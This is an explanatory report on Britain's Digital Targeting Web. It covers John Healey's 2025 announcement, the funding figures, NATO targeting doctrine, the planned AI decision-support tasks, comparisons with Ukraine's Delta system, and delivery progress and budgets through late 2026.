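# John Healey on the Digital Targeting Web and AI in Military Decisions

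## What did John Healey announce, and why did he say faster targeting matters?

The digital targeting web is a planned set of linked British military systems. It would pass information about a target from any sensor that detects it, through a decision-maker, to any suitable weapon. John Healey, a Labour politician, announced it in May 2025 as Secretary of State for Defence, a post he held from July 2024 until he resigned on 11 June 2026. Since 20 July 2026 he has been Chancellor of the Exchequer, the UK's finance minister.

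Healey took the idea for the web from the Strategic Defence Review (SDR), which Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, launched in July 2024 and assigned to three outsiders: Lord Robertson, a former secretary general of NATO; General Sir Richard Barrons, a retired army officer; and Fiona Hill, a foreign policy expert. The UK Ministry of Defence published their report, *The Strategic Defence Review 2025* (2025), on 2 June 2025, and the government accepted all 62 recommendations. In the fifth, the reviewers asked for a digital targeting web in 2027, with a first usable version, or "minimum viable product", in 2026. They wanted it partly because they thought one concrete goal might also help the ministry join up the rest of its computer systems, which they said it had failed to do before.

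Officials describe the web in terms of sensors, deciders and effectors. According to POST (2026), the UK Parliament's science and technology office, sensors detect threats or opportunities, deciders analyse the sensor data and choose a response, and effectors carry it out. Effectors include jammers and cyber operations as well as weapons in the everyday sense. The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. It has often stayed within one service, for example from an army drone to an army gun. In a web, any sensor could feed any effector, so a commander would have more ways to act and would spend less time waiting for the right one.

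### The promise at Corsham

The UK Ministry of Defence published the news on 29 May 2025, four days before the review, to coincide with Healey's visit to the military's cyber headquarters at Corsham in Wiltshire. Its press release, *UK to deliver pioneering battlefield system and bolster cyber warfare capabilities*, promised more than £1 billion for the web and delivery by 2027. It gave an example, taken almost unchanged from the review, in which a sensor on a ship or in space spots a threat and an F-35 fighter jet, a drone or a cyber operation then disables it. The release also announced a new Cyber and Electromagnetic Command to lead the defence of military networks and bring together expertise in jamming and interception.

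Official sources give different figures for the sum. Healey's foreword to the review and the press release both give "more than £1bn", and Healey gave MPs the same figure on 2 June in *Strategic Defence Review oral statement*. But the UK Ministry of Defence's official two-page summary, *Strategic Defence Review 2025* (2025), gives "up to £1bn". On 17 June, at the defence think tank RUSI, Healey (2025) spoke of "£1 billion of new investment" in *Defence Secretary RUSI Land Warfare Conference 2025 speech*.

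The difference in wording may only be loose drafting, but spending £600 million would be consistent with "up to" and fall short of "more than". The summary also gives a broader purpose for the money, "the digital integration of our Armed Forces", which could include networks and data storage that the ministry needed anyway. In these statements, neither Healey nor his officials said how many years the spending would cover, although they gave "this Parliament" as the timeframe for several accompanying promises. The reviewers' recommendation set a deadline for the web but did not include a cost. Healey added the funding, and told the RUSI audience that he had made the commitment to meet the reviewers' challenge.

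### The case for speed

Healey never set out the case for the web as a single argument, but pieced together from what he and his ministry published in 2025, it is roughly this. Ukraine held off Russia by finding and hitting targets quickly and in large numbers. The side that gets new technology to its troops first has the advantage. Forces that share information act faster, and being able to win a war makes them less likely to have to fight one.

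The claim about Ukraine comes more from the ministry than from Healey. Officials wrote in the body of the press release that Ukrainian forces had halted an encircling Russian advance early in the war because they could find the enemy and attack at speed and at scale. Healey's own quotation in the release refers only to "hard-fought lessons". When he gave evidence from Ukraine, it was nearly all about drones. At RUSI he said that drones were killing more people than artillery, and that a little over 100 of them had destroyed or damaged more than 50 Russian strategic bombers in a single operation. In October, Healey (2025), in *Defence Secretary John Healey MP Mansion House Defence and Security Lecture 2025*, put their share of casualties at 80 per cent. He added that someone is watching every inch of the battlefield all the time, which is a point about sensors. But his evidence is mostly about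 a weapon, and it doesn't show that linking sensors to weapons gave Ukraine its edge, which is the claim that would support building a web.

Healey wrote in the foreword that whoever equips their forces with technology quickest "will win". In the Commons, on the day the foreword appeared, he said that side "will have the advantage", a weaker claim that is much easier to defend. Grace Cassy, one of six people who worked on the review alongside its three leaders, calls the stronger claim "tempo dominance" in Chatham House's *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (2025). The term refers to the maxim that victory goes to the side that learns and adapts fastest.

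Healey moved between two meanings of speed. One is how fast a country buys and adapts equipment. Britain is very slow at this, and the reviewers found that the ministry took 6.5 years on average to award a contract worth more than £20 million. The other is how fast a force can hit a target after seeing it, which may be measured in minutes. A digital targeting web directly affects the speed of targeting but does little by itself to speed up procurement, so an army with an excellent web could still wait until the next decade for its drones. Cassy partly connects the two by arguing that work on the web will speed up upgrades to the ministry's cloud and AI. That is plausible, though it makes the web a management tool as much as a military one. Healey kept returning to the speed of procurement. In evidence that appears in the House of Commons Defence Committee's *The work of the Secretary of State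 for Defence* (2026), he told MPs that his wider reforms were meant to get technology and equipment more quickly to the people who fight.

The strongest part of Healey's case is that connecting forces makes them faster. He promised forces that could "act at speeds never seen before", because ships, aircraft, tanks and their operators would share information instantly. According to the reviewers, the Navy, Army and Air Force had largely developed separately, with their own designs, equipment and training, and joined up only once they reached the battlefield. If a ship's radar detects something that an aircraft could hit, and the two have no common data link, somebody has to pass the message on by other means. A shared link saves time by removing that step, but the time saved matters only if the information is right and a weapon is in range.

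Healey also appealed to deterrence. "We prevent wars by being strong enough to fight and win them," he told the Commons, and he credited this principle with NATO's success over 75 years. The reviewers made a stronger claim about the web itself, writing that "its very existence contributes to deterrence". This is the hardest step to check. NATO's record owes a good deal to nuclear weapons and American troops, so it reveals little about what faster targeting would add. Deterrence depends on what an opponent believes, and an opponent may doubt that a half-built network works. Military AI could also accelerate crises and lower the threshold for conflict, according to a 2025 United Nations report cited by POST.

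### Who mentioned AI

In the Corsham press release, the ministry promises "new AI and software", while Healey's quotation is about connection, speed and digital talent and doesn't mention AI. The split is similar in UK Defence Journal's *Army promises tenfold increase in lethality*, where Healey talks about technology that would give troops "the edge" and the ministry talks about AI for faster and more precise targeting. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that Healey was distancing himself from AI.

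His other statements don't support this. Reporting on the Corsham visit, BBC News' *UK turns to AI and drones for new battlefield strategy* (2025) paraphrases Healey as saying that the new technology would harness AI, but the words it quotes directly are "The keyboard is now a weapon of war". At RUSI he said explicitly that Britain was investing in "AI and drones to strike further and faster" through Project Asgard, an Army scheme that links sensors to weapons, and that the lessons from Asgard would feed into the web. In the Mansion House lecture he didn't mention the web, but he named AI first among the advances that would change war faster than at any time in history, and he called for forces that could fight in every domain (land, sea, air, space and cyberspace) together.

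Healey did not describe a machine making a decision in these speeches and statements. The reviewers wrote of "military systems making decisions at machine-speed" in their overview, but this was in a general passage about modern warfare. In their box on the web, they claimed only that AI would inform it. Barrons, one of the three reviewers, went further a year later, telling Forces News that the web would connect any sensor to any effector through data in the cloud "managed by AI". A defence official had given Janes, the defence publisher, much the same description on 2 June 2025, and also said that the web drew on lessons from Ukraine, Gaza and other conflicts. The press release mentions only Ukraine, as did Healey when he drew lessons for British forces.

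By January 2026 Healey was using something close to a stock phrase. POST quotes him as saying that month that integrating the forces would "deliver increased scale, speed, and precision". The reviewers had used the word "precision" before him; in 2025 he had talked about the web's speed, reach and connection. His junior ministers handled detailed questions in Parliament. Pollard (2026), in *Military Intelligence*, replied on 21 January to a question about whether the web was on schedule, and two weeks later Carns (2026), in *Armed Forces*, addressed the target date for integration.

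### What Ukraine's Delta does and doesn't show

Ukraine already has something like a targeting web, called Delta. It puts drone video, satellite images, radar tracks and reports from the front on a shared digital map, which commanders at every level can open on a laptop or phone. Healey did not name Delta in his 2025 statements on the review, but POST cites it as a similar system and says it supported "up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025".

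POST attributes that number to Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, part of the government that built the system and has reason to promote it. Janes reported a nearly identical figure from a social media post of 6 August 2025 by Denys Shmyhal, then Ukraine's defence minister, though he wrote of more than 2,000 targets a day, not up to 2,000. According to Scroll.media's *DELTA Officially Adopted by All Defense Forces*, Shmyhal also said that strike drones alone had destroyed or damaged over half a million targets in a year. That is about 1,400 a day, so 2,000 was probably the rate that summer and not the average. Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* (2025) reported 130,000 targets in two months that October, or a little over 2,100 a day, which is consistent with the summer rate.

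The rate has since risen substantially. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (2026) reports a daily average of over 6,600 drone strikes in June 2026.

These numbers are large even if self-interest has inflated them considerably. They show that an army fighting a major war can use a shared targeting system to hit and record thousands of targets a day, month after month. Before the war in Ukraine, a sceptic could have dismissed that as an unrealistic claim by a contractor.

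The totals don't show how many of the strikes would have happened without Delta. Any strike that passes through Delta counts as one it supported, whether the system found the target or only logged the result. There is also no count of failures. In Ukrinform's *Mission Control system records more than 2,800 strikes per day*, which covers another Ukrainian system for recording strikes, deputy defence minister Yuriy Myronenko acknowledged that officials could see every effective mission, but "we also want to see all ineffective missions". Units also have a motive to report hits, which is another reason to read the totals with some care. According to the office of the President of Ukraine, they earn points for each hit and exchange them for drones and other equipment.

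The largest omission is the supply of drones. The daily count can roughly triple in a year because the software improved, the factories delivered more drones, or more Russians were within reach, and the total doesn't separate these causes. In his RUSI speech, Healey said that the British Army would begin to receive 3,000 strike drones that summer. If each successful strike used one drone and none missed, Ukraine's 2025 rate would use up that stock in a day and a half. Britain would fight differently, since it has F-35s and long-range missiles and expects to have allies beside it, and Healey did promise £6 billion for munitions alongside the web, but faster targeting would be of little use for strikes without enough weapons.

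To show how well drones find targets, Healey told the same audience that Russian troops had given up armoured vehicles for motorbikes to avoid detection. His example also shows that opponents adapt. Software trained to recognise tanks is less useful against a soldier on a motorbike, so someone has to keep retraining it.

Data on how long targeting takes would be better evidence for Healey's argument than data on strikes, and a little exists. According to Business Insider's *Ukraine's digital war tool cut the time between finding and striking Russian targets*, Myronenko said that before Delta it could take as much as 72 hours to get from detecting a target to relaying the data for a strike, and that it now takes minutes. This is the kind of gain Healey promised, but it is one official's comparison, and it seems to compare a slow case from before Delta with a fast one from now.

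How Ukraine developed Delta also matters. A Ukrainian defence innovation centre has worked on it since 2016, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Battlefield Innovation* (2024). CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* describes how it began as a single focused application and grew as the developers kept adding to it. Britain, by contrast, gave itself about two years and began with a top-down plan to link everything.

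Delta and the Digital Targeting Web may be meant for different jobs. Delta's totals come from drones, and much of their work is dynamic targeting, which means striking things that appear or move during the fighting. *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web*, by the think tank RUSI, finds that the British effort has so far concentrated on deliberate targeting, where staff choose and study the targets in advance. Speed is useful there too, but seldom because a vehicle might drive off before it can be hit.

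## How is the web meant to work, and what would AI do in it?

British forces choose and strike targets by a procedure that they share with the rest of NATO, and the web would speed up that procedure without replacing it. In NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting*, the procedure is a cycle of six phases:

1. Objectives and guidance. The commander turns political direction into military objectives and sets limits on what forces may attack.
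2. Target development. Staff study how the enemy's forces fit together, pick out individual targets and consult lawyers on whether an attack would be lawful. A board, normally with the commander in the chair, then validates the targets.
3. Capabilities analysis. Specialists work out which weapon, or which other action, would have the desired effect, and estimate the harm to civilians.
4. Commander's decision. The commander approves a ranked list of targets and assigns forces to them.
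5. Planning and execution. Units plan their missions and carry them out. They should call off an attack if the target turns out not to be a military one, or if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive.
6. Assessment. Staff check what the attack achieved and recommend whether to repeat it.

Software can probably save the most time in target development, capabilities analysis and assessment, where much of the work is collecting, comparing and calculating. It can also get orders to units faster. It can do little for the guidance and the commander's decision, which are matters of judgement. Parts of target development also require judgement. A computer could assemble a file on a power station in minutes, but if the station supplies both a town and an army base, someone still has to decide whether it is a lawful target. Software can also model a blast, but the commander has to decide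 whether the expected deaths would be excessive. NATO describes its method for estimating civilian harm as a way to "aid and not replace the judgement of the commander".

In deliberate targeting, staff take targets through this cycle in advance, and forces then strike them at a set time or hold them on call. In dynamic targeting, staff still identify, validate and prioritise each target, but they must do so within the current period of operations, usually 24 hours.

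Deliberate and dynamic targeting overlap. Staff may plan an attack on a missile launcher without knowing where it will be, and forces then strike it dynamically once someone finds it. So work on deliberate targeting can make later strikes faster. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, from August 2026, gives the extreme example of the American operation against Iran that February, which reportedly included nearly 900 strikes in its first 12 hours. The paper attributes this to decades of accumulated data. That is a decent reason for Britain to start with deliberate targeting, even if the public examples of the web in use are more dramatic.

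### No single system

The Ministry of Defence's published review covers the web in only a few sentences, a box and a diagram. In the diagram, which the Elcano Royal Institute's *The UK Strategic Defence Review (SDR), cyber and British warfare* reproduces from page 49, a web surrounds the armed forces and connects any sensor, deciders and any effector. The web represents a "common data fabric", software that lets people find and combine data from many places and formats. Rozouvan's *UK SDR 2025* (2025) reports from the review that deciders analyse information partly through "human-machine teaming", so a decider is usually best understood as a person working with software.

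Luke Pollard, a defence minister, told MPs on 5 February 2026 that the web was "an interconnected ecosystem of systems, processes, and capabilities" rather than a single system or platform (Allison, *UK Digital Targeting Web minimum product due this year*, 2026). "Ecosystem" is vague, but the description is probably accurate. At the DSEI arms fair in 2025, Brigadier Richard Alston estimated that about 70% of what the web needs already exists and said that the challenge was to orchestrate it (DSEI Gateway News, *UK outlines key requirements for Digital Targeting Web*, 2025). The drawback is that nobody can test an ecosystem by simply switching it on.

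The first version will do less than the diagram shows. In January 2026 Pollard said that, in outline, it would digitise "selected targeting processes". That could mean replacing the long documents in which staff now present targets, which would be useful but much less ambitious than having a ship's radar direct an F-35.

The Ministry of Defence's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), which it released to industry on 20 March 2026 and planned to revise every quarter, lists six problems: getting data out of separate systems, combining it, helping people decide, keeping the web running for units in the field, upgrading it safely, and training its users. Under each problem, officials put questions to companies, some of them very basic, such as "How do we combine and fuse data to generate information/insight?" Officials write these documents to invite ideas, so they may already have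 an answer, but they were still asking this about nine months before the deadline for a first version. For the first round of work they chose a fairly contained problem, how Britain takes part in NATO's targeting, according to *Introducing the Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book* (2026) by techUK, the technology trade body.

### From sensor to weapon

The web starts with sensors: radars, satellites, drones, receivers that pick up enemy signals, and soldiers who report what they see. Many of these exist already, and the web would add a way to redirect them. The government's defence laboratory, Dstl, has developed algorithms that give sensors new tasks as targets appear or sensors become free, according to its *Building the Digital Targeting Web*. Dstl calls this Reactive ISR (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance) and has demonstrated it at a NATO exercise.

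The next layer is shared data and common standards. Two systems can exchange a message and still misunderstand it if, for example, they use different codes for the same vehicle. The Challenge Book asks for software that translates between data-labelling formats, rather than imposing a single format. It also asks for a master catalogue of known objects and an agreed vocabulary for describing them. With 20 systems, engineers would need to maintain 190 pairings if each system translated directly to every other, but only 20 if each translated to a common vocabulary.

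Some standards already exist. Dstl developed SAPIENT, which lets AI-enabled sensors work together on one network. It became a British standard in July 2023 and is widely used in anti-drone systems. Dstl's AI Passport does a similar job for AI components, making it easier for the forces to add new ones.

Data and software both depend on the digital backbone, which Defence Digital, the ministry's IT organisation, runs as a separate programme. POST says the programme combines 11 sets of services. It would give the forces shared networks and cloud computing, data sharing, and access to AI. The web also needs the Secret Cloud, a platform for storing and sharing information classified as Secret. Grace Cassy, who worked on the review, wrote for Chatham House that "talk of deploying AI and drones will remain just talk" without trusted networks, a data fabric and this cloud.

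A unit with a poor connection can make only limited use of a distant cloud. Rear Admiral Paul Stroude, a director at the command that leads the web, told the DSEI audience that deployed units would need modern local networks and more computing power of their own. He also wanted to close gaps in Link 16 and Link 22, the radio data links NATO forces use to exchange tactical information.

Decision support software would use all this to offer people options, and effectors would carry out what they choose. To suggest an effector, the software needs data on where the effector is, whether it is ready and what it would do to the target. This data is harder to get across an alliance. Officials want to send British targeting data directly to allied weapons, but NATO acknowledges that countries typically keep technical data on their weapons' effects to themselves. A British system might therefore identify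 an allied gun in range but be unable to estimate the damage it would do.

### The jobs for AI

The Challenge Book names or implies six tasks for AI. POST describes one of them, matching weapons to targets, in a little more detail.

| Task | What goes in | What comes out | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting possible targets | Images and other data from drones, satellites and other sensors | Possible threats | Operators, who check them |
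| Merging reports | Reports from sensors, allies and public sources | One data feed and a shared picture | Headquarters staff and units |
| Ranking targets | Possible targets, with their risk and the mission's objectives | A list in order of priority, with recommendations | Commanders |
| Matching targets to weapons | A target's details and the effectors available | A suggested weapon or set of options | Commanders |
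| Redirecting drones | Surveillance needs and available drones | New tasks for the drones | The drones and their operators |
| Predicting movement | Data on the enemy's activity | A forecast of where the enemy will go | Commanders and planners |

Developers usually train software to spot objects in imagery by showing it labelled pictures. For each object it finds in a new image, the software gives a location, a label such as "tank", and a score for how likely the label is to be right. Someone has to choose the score at which an analyst gets an alert. Lowering that threshold means analysts miss fewer tanks but get more false alarms. To merge reports, the software compares the time, place and type in two of them to judge whether they describe the same object. This also involves a trade-off, between counting one tank as two and counting two as one. The Challenge Book sets no numerical standard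 of accuracy for either task.

The software ranks targets by priorities that somebody has set, based on the commander's guidance from the start of the targeting cycle. If the guidance changes and nobody updates the software, the list will be wrong even if every target on it is real.

In the Ministry of Defence's example of these tasks, operators validate the AI's outputs and check that they comply with the rules of engagement, but the AI re-tasks surveillance drones itself. Surveillance drones don't hurt anyone directly, but what they watch affects who becomes a target, because analysts are much less likely to pick out something that no sensor has observed.

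The laboratory's research also goes beyond single tasks. In a project called Machine Speed Command and Control, Dstl built a prototype in which people and many AI agents worked together on running an operational headquarters.

### Drones and a tank

POST has published two hypothetical cases that show how the parts might fit together. In one, a Royal Navy ship detects several enemy drones heading for a British island base. The ship destroys some of them, but the rest get past. POST doesn't specify who, or what, gave the order to fire. The ship's preliminary identification of the threat then goes automatically to a nearby headquarters. People there confirm the threat, decide what to do and order an RAF jet in the area to shoot down the remaining drones. Troops at the base also receive the information, so they can track the drones and prepare their air defences.

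The automatic step could matter a lot here, because a drone flying at 180 km/h covers three kilometres a minute. If somebody needs five minutes to pass on a warning by voice, the drones are 15 kilometres closer when it arrives. The web also gives the base a second chance if the jet misses. It doesn't shorten the time people at the headquarters take to decide, though it may give them better information.

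In the other case, a ground radar detects what may be an enemy tank. The information passes through digital systems, and a commander learns that a nearby reconnaissance drone could check. The commander presumably decides to send it. The drone confirms the tank's position, and the system matches the target to the best weapon nearby, which could be a friendly tank, an armed drone or artillery.

POST's account ends there, before anyone has ordered a strike. POST calls the web a decision support system for human operators, so it has probably left out the commander's approval, but that is the most important decision in the sequence. A smaller gap is that NATO requires staff to establish both a target's location and its function before an attack, while the drone in this example confirms only the location. A tank in the right place could be a decoy or belong to an ally.

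The tank is a clear case of dynamic targeting. Shooting down drones that are attacking a base is closer to self-defence, which NATO's targeting procedure expressly does not limit. So neither case illustrates deliberate targeting.

### Who runs it

The Cyber and Specialist Operations Command (CSOC), formerly Strategic Command, is responsible for what the web achieves. The National Armaments Director Group, which oversees defence procurement, is responsible for building it. The Challenge Book assigns the overall design to the armaments group and has CSOC define the boundaries between services. Pollard told MPs in January 2026 that a new Defence Targeting Enterprise Office would help coordinate the work across the forces.

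Coordination is about as far as CSOC's power goes. According to RUSI, it has "limited authority to compel" the Army, Navy and Air Force, which remain accountable for their own targeting systems. Those systems are the raw material of the web:

- The Army has Project Asgard, which is meant to help soldiers find and attack targets from much greater distances.
- The Navy has the Maritime Fighting Web, intended to connect crewed and uncrewed vessels, and Strike Net, which Stroude listed among the systems to integrate first.
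- The RAF has Nexus, which passes information directly between aircraft and units on the ground.

RUSI's researchers considered this decentralised approach critical to meeting the 2027 deadline, because the services could build on what they already had. But the researchers also warned that it risked entrenching separate approaches, the problem the web is supposed to solve. They thought the Military Strategic Headquarters, which sits above the services, might eventually have to issue orders.

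### Old systems, jamming and bad data

RUSI reported in 2025 that the ministry didn't understand what its own digital systems looked like, which makes them hard to connect. Many are old and don't share data easily. The reviewers wanted the ministry to retire such systems because they created an "intolerable" risk of cyberattack. In the Challenge Book, by contrast, officials want to build on existing equipment and make old data sources work alongside new ones. Translation software is the quicker solution, and probably the only one available by 2027, but it makes it easier to put off replacing the old systems. RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, from November 2026, says the project has strong foundations. It recommends tests at a realistic scale and publication of the technical design and standards, so that the forces and their suppliers can build to the same plan.

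An enemy will try to jam radio links and satellite navigation, and a British unit may switch off its own transmitters to avoid detection. Officials want a unit that loses its connection to keep its most important functions running, store its data locally and send the backlog when the connection returns, starting with the most urgent messages. Stroude's plans include jam-resistant satellite navigation, other ways of finding position and time, and portable stations that broadcast a time signal by eLoran, a ground-based radio system.

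Without a shared time signal, the software may count one vehicle twice. A vehicle at 60 km/h moves about 17 metres a second, so if two sensors' clocks differ by ten seconds, their reports can place it about 170 metres apart. Storing messages until the link returns prevents data loss, but the messages may be out of date when they arrive. If a report on a moving tank arrives ten minutes late, the commander's screen has to make it obvious that the position is old.

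A faulty radar on a separate system misleads its own operators, but on a web it could mislead everyone who shares the data. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by the AI Now Institute and Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, points out that faulty sensors and mislabelled data can make decision support systems less reliable. The problem gets worse when errors are repeated. For example, an allied headquarters might receive a false report from a British radar and send it back. If British software treats the returning report as new, one error looks like two independent sightings.

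The Ministry of Defence's main answer is to make data traceable to its source and keep a record that nobody can alter. These measures would expose the repeated report, as long as the source label survives every transfer between systems and allies. Officials are still asking industry how to ensure this when they combine sources. The measures would not reveal that the radar was wrong. To discover that error, the commander needs a different kind of sensor, like the drone in the tank example, and enough time to wait for its results.

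## What had been paid for and delivered by December 2026?

By early December 2026 the Ministry of Defence had tested parts of the Digital Targeting Web in Estonia and Norway, and planned to spend £1.8 billion on it by March 2030. The first usable version was due by the end of the month. In RUSI's assessment of 3 November, the researcher Noah Sylvia still described that version as a government commitment rather than something the forces had received.

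### The deadlines

In an earlier assessment, published in October 2025, RUSI gave the timetable as a first version by the end of 2026 and "full operational capability" by the end of 2027. But on 5 January 2026 defence minister Luke Pollard told MPs that the government would set no target date for full implementation. His reason was that the web will never stop changing, because Britain has to keep adapting how it finds and strikes targets to stay competitive. He called the 2026 version the "first elements" of the web and said officials were still working out the details.

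Pollard was partly right, because opponents adapt and any date for finishing the software would be fictional. But the ministry could still promise that by a certain month a Navy radar track would reach an RAF headquarters within a minute, and keep improving the system afterwards. A RUSI paper had already made much the same objection, warning that officials would frustrate everyone involved if they treated flexibility as incompatible with measurable targets. The only objective officials had given industry was to increase the scale, pace and precision of targeting by 2030, and almost any improvement would meet that.

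Later in January an MP asked whether the plans for 2027 were on schedule. Pollard answered that the ministry was "progressing plans" and would monitor progress so that delivery "remains on track". His answer suggested that they were, but he didn't name anything that had to work by 2027.

The Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan*, published on 30 June 2026, lists "raising the Digital Targeting Web to its full operating capability" among the investments for 2030 to 2035. That is at least two years later than the date RUSI had reported. Officials may have meant something more ambitious by "full operating capability" in 2026 than in 2025, but without a definition nobody outside the ministry can tell whether the project was delayed or its scope changed. Either way, anything the forces get in 2027 will be an intermediate version. The reviewers asked for "a digital targeting web in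 2027", and the ministry could apply that description to quite a modest set of working links.

The Secret Cloud, which the ministry calls the web's foundation, was also unfinished. Officials expected a first version "later in 2026", at about the same time as the first system built on it. According to RUSI's 2025 assessment, the cloud appeared to have missed two deadlines already. If it is delayed again, the ministry can probably still digitise some targeting paperwork on existing networks, but it will find it much harder to share secret data across all the forces.

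### Asgard, the main early test

Project Asgard, the Army's own system of this kind, links armoured vehicles and other existing equipment with drones, AI and long-range weapons. The Army calls this method "recce-strike" (recce is short for reconnaissance) and wants every level of the force, from corps to platoon, to fight this way.

British soldiers took parts of Asgard to Estonia in May 2025 for Exercise Spring Storm, that country's largest annual military exercise. The Army spent more than four weeks there and brought over 2,500 people and 300 vehicles from Britain for the exercise as a whole. In the investment plan, the ministry says only that "elements" of Asgard took part, alongside trials of uncrewed ground and air vehicles, and doesn't identify which sensors fed which weapons.

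The ministry claims that Asgard is reducing the time British forces in Estonia need to detect a target, decide what to do and strike. It gives no times for any of those steps, before or after Asgard, whereas Ukraine's claim for Delta includes a before-and-after comparison. The source of any saving also matters. If a drone's video reached headquarters sooner, the network saved the time, but if officers approved strikes more quickly, the exercise may mostly have shown that they were willing to spend less time on the decision.

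An exercise is also a good chance to measure accuracy, because the organisers know where the targets are. They can count how many the system missed and how many it mislabelled, which is almost impossible in a real war. The ministry included neither count in the plan's account of Spring Storm. Without them, it's hard to judge a faster system, because speed doesn't help a force that finds the wrong vehicle.

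The claim about "lethality" is vaguer still. The ministry says its investments will make the Army ten times more lethal, but in the plan's chapter on land forces, officials don't define lethality or say how they would measure it. It could mean targets destroyed per day, the distance at which the Army can hit them, or enemy losses for each British one, and a tenfold rise in one of these could leave the others almost unchanged. The ministry also attributes the increase to more than £20 billion of spending on missiles, armoured vehicles, drones and AI together, so Asgard would account for only part of it.

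Air Vice-Marshal Simon Strasdin, who directs the military's Integrated Warfare Centre, said in March 2026 that the UK Commando Force had since tested the web's "first evolution" in Norway, and that an "incremental uplift" would follow by the end of the year, according to *UK DIP 2026*, a Janes article by Rozouvan (2026). "Incremental uplift" is a more cautious phrase than "minimum viable product", though he may have meant the same thing. Janes reported no results from the test. The choice of unit makes sense, since the ministry is refocusing the commandos on the High North.

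Janes reported that hundreds of soldiers used the web as part of Asgard in another exercise, Arrcade Strike, in May 2026. The ministry instead describes Asgard as connecting surveillance to firepower through the web. Both descriptions are probably fair, because Asgard is a working Army network as well as one of the systems that make up the web. Asgard is good evidence that one service can connect its own equipment, but weaker evidence that three services can connect theirs, which is harder.

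### The suppliers

In its 2025 assessment, RUSI reported that the teams building the targeting web would have no dedicated funding until 2027, the year the initial capability was due. Until then, firms would have to work under their existing contracts with the ministry, or invest their own time and hope to be paid later. Large defence companies can afford to wait, but a start-up with a year's cash usually can't, unless it becomes a subcontractor or has very patient investors. This is awkward for a project that was supposed to bring in new technology quickly.

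In September 2025 the ministry announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data analytics company, to develop AI for military planning and targeting. The partnership raised concern that British forces would come to rely on a foreign firm for software central to their operations. The ministry has since given AI targeting contracts to 26 companies, which makes it less dependent on any one of them.

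The investment plan refers to a "UK sovereign Digital Targeting Web", which ought to mean one that Britain can run and alter without anyone else's permission. That is hard to reconcile with heavy reliance on Palantir. Keeping the data in Britain would help, but after a few years the staff know one company's tools, the other systems use its formats, and replacing it means retraining people and rebuilding connections while the forces are using them. But Britain already depends on American suppliers for some of its most important weapons, including the F-35 jet in the government's own example of the web in action, so Palantir would add to an existing dependence.

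The best protection is a set of common standards that let the ministry swap one supplier's product for another's. RUSI noted that officials planned a single test and reference centre for such standards, and thought this better than the ministry's previous approach. But the officials also wanted industry experts to lead in writing the standards. A company leading that work has an interest in rules that suit its own products, and RUSI warned of "vendor-driven distortions" that could undermine competition.

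### How much money, and is it new?

The ministry gives several figures for the web in the investment plan, and they are easy to confuse:

| What the money is for | Amount | Financial years |
|---|---|---|
| Digital targeting web, total | £1.8bn | 2026/27 to 2029/30 |
| Digital backbone, total | £5.5bn | 2026/27 to 2029/30 |
| "Most transformative" investments in the web | £740m | 2026/27 to 2029/30 |
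| "Most transformative" investments in the backbone | £420m | 2026/27 to 2029/30 |
| Web and backbone together | At least £17bn | 2030 to 2035 |

The £740 million covers targeting, analysis of imagery and maps, the Secret Cloud, and more resilient sources of position and time data. The £420 million is for replacing fragmented networks with a single platform.

News reports mostly treated the £1.8 billion as a big increase. Janes called it "additional". The government had rounded it up to "nearly £2 billion" in the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Investment Plan oral statement*, and the trade publication Airforce Technology described that as exactly double the original commitment. It isn't quite double, and the comparison may not be fair, because Healey's "more than £1 billion" had no stated period, whereas the £1.8 billion covers four years.

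The ministry doesn't say in the plan how much of the £1.8 billion is new. For the Typhoon fighter, it lists £5.4 billion in total and £1.1 billion among the most transformative investments, and elsewhere it calls that £1.1 billion "new investment". Similarly, it lists £450 million in total for the Army's surveillance drones and calls £310 million of it "additional". If the same is true of the web, the new money is £740 million, plus £420 million for the backbone, and the rest of the £1.8 billion was going to existing programmes. *DefTech and the DIP*, from the trade body techUK, supports part of this reading by calling the £420 million a "top-up", but it also gives £1.8 billion as the total for the backbone, which in the plan is the total for the web.

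On that reading, the new money comes to £1.16 billion, which would closely match "more than £1 billion". Healey's promise would then have survived almost unchanged, and the total would be larger because it uses a wider definition of the web. But this is an inference, and the plan isn't consistent enough to settle it, since officials give the same figure in both places for Asgard and the Challenger 3 tank.

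The plan's totals don't quite match either. The web and the backbone add up to £7.3 billion in one table, but an annex gives a combined £7.5 billion, a larger gap than rounding can explain. Some related spending is listed under other headings. The Army's budget includes £370 million for Asgard, on top of about £100 million already spent, and most of the weapons that the web would direct.

In the notes to the plan, officials describe these sums as indicative and not binding, and say that they may defer, re-scope or cancel programmes. The ministry also needs to save £10.7 billion over the four years, and £8.4 billion of that depends on plans that it rates as less mature. At £1.8 billion, the web is about 0.6 per cent of the £298 billion defence budget for the period, so paying for it shouldn't be difficult. But if the savings fall through, the web is at risk because software is easier to trim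 than a half-built submarine.

### Healey's resignation and return

Healey resigned on 11 June 2026, before the plan came out, because he thought it provided too little money. The National's *John Healey resigns over defence investment plan which makes UK less safe* (2026) reported that Starmer and Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, were arguing for a £15 billion package, while defence officials wanted £28 billion over four years. In his letter to Starmer, Healey wrote that the prime minister had been "unable", and the Treasury "unwilling", to commit what the country needed. He said the proposal he received that Monday fell well short and could make the country less safe.

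General Barrons, one of the defence review's three leaders, was harsher. In Chatham House's *John Healey's resignation highlights profound strategic failure in the UK government's approach* (2026), he blamed a lack of competence in government and said it was also damaging Britain's reputation with its allies.

Less than three weeks later Dan Jarvis, the new Defence Secretary, published the plan with a £15 billion increase in the ministry's spending power. The National had reported the same figure before Healey resigned, so his departure doesn't seem to have won the ministry a larger settlement. Healey had objected to the overall sum, and the web fared rather well in the plan he rejected.

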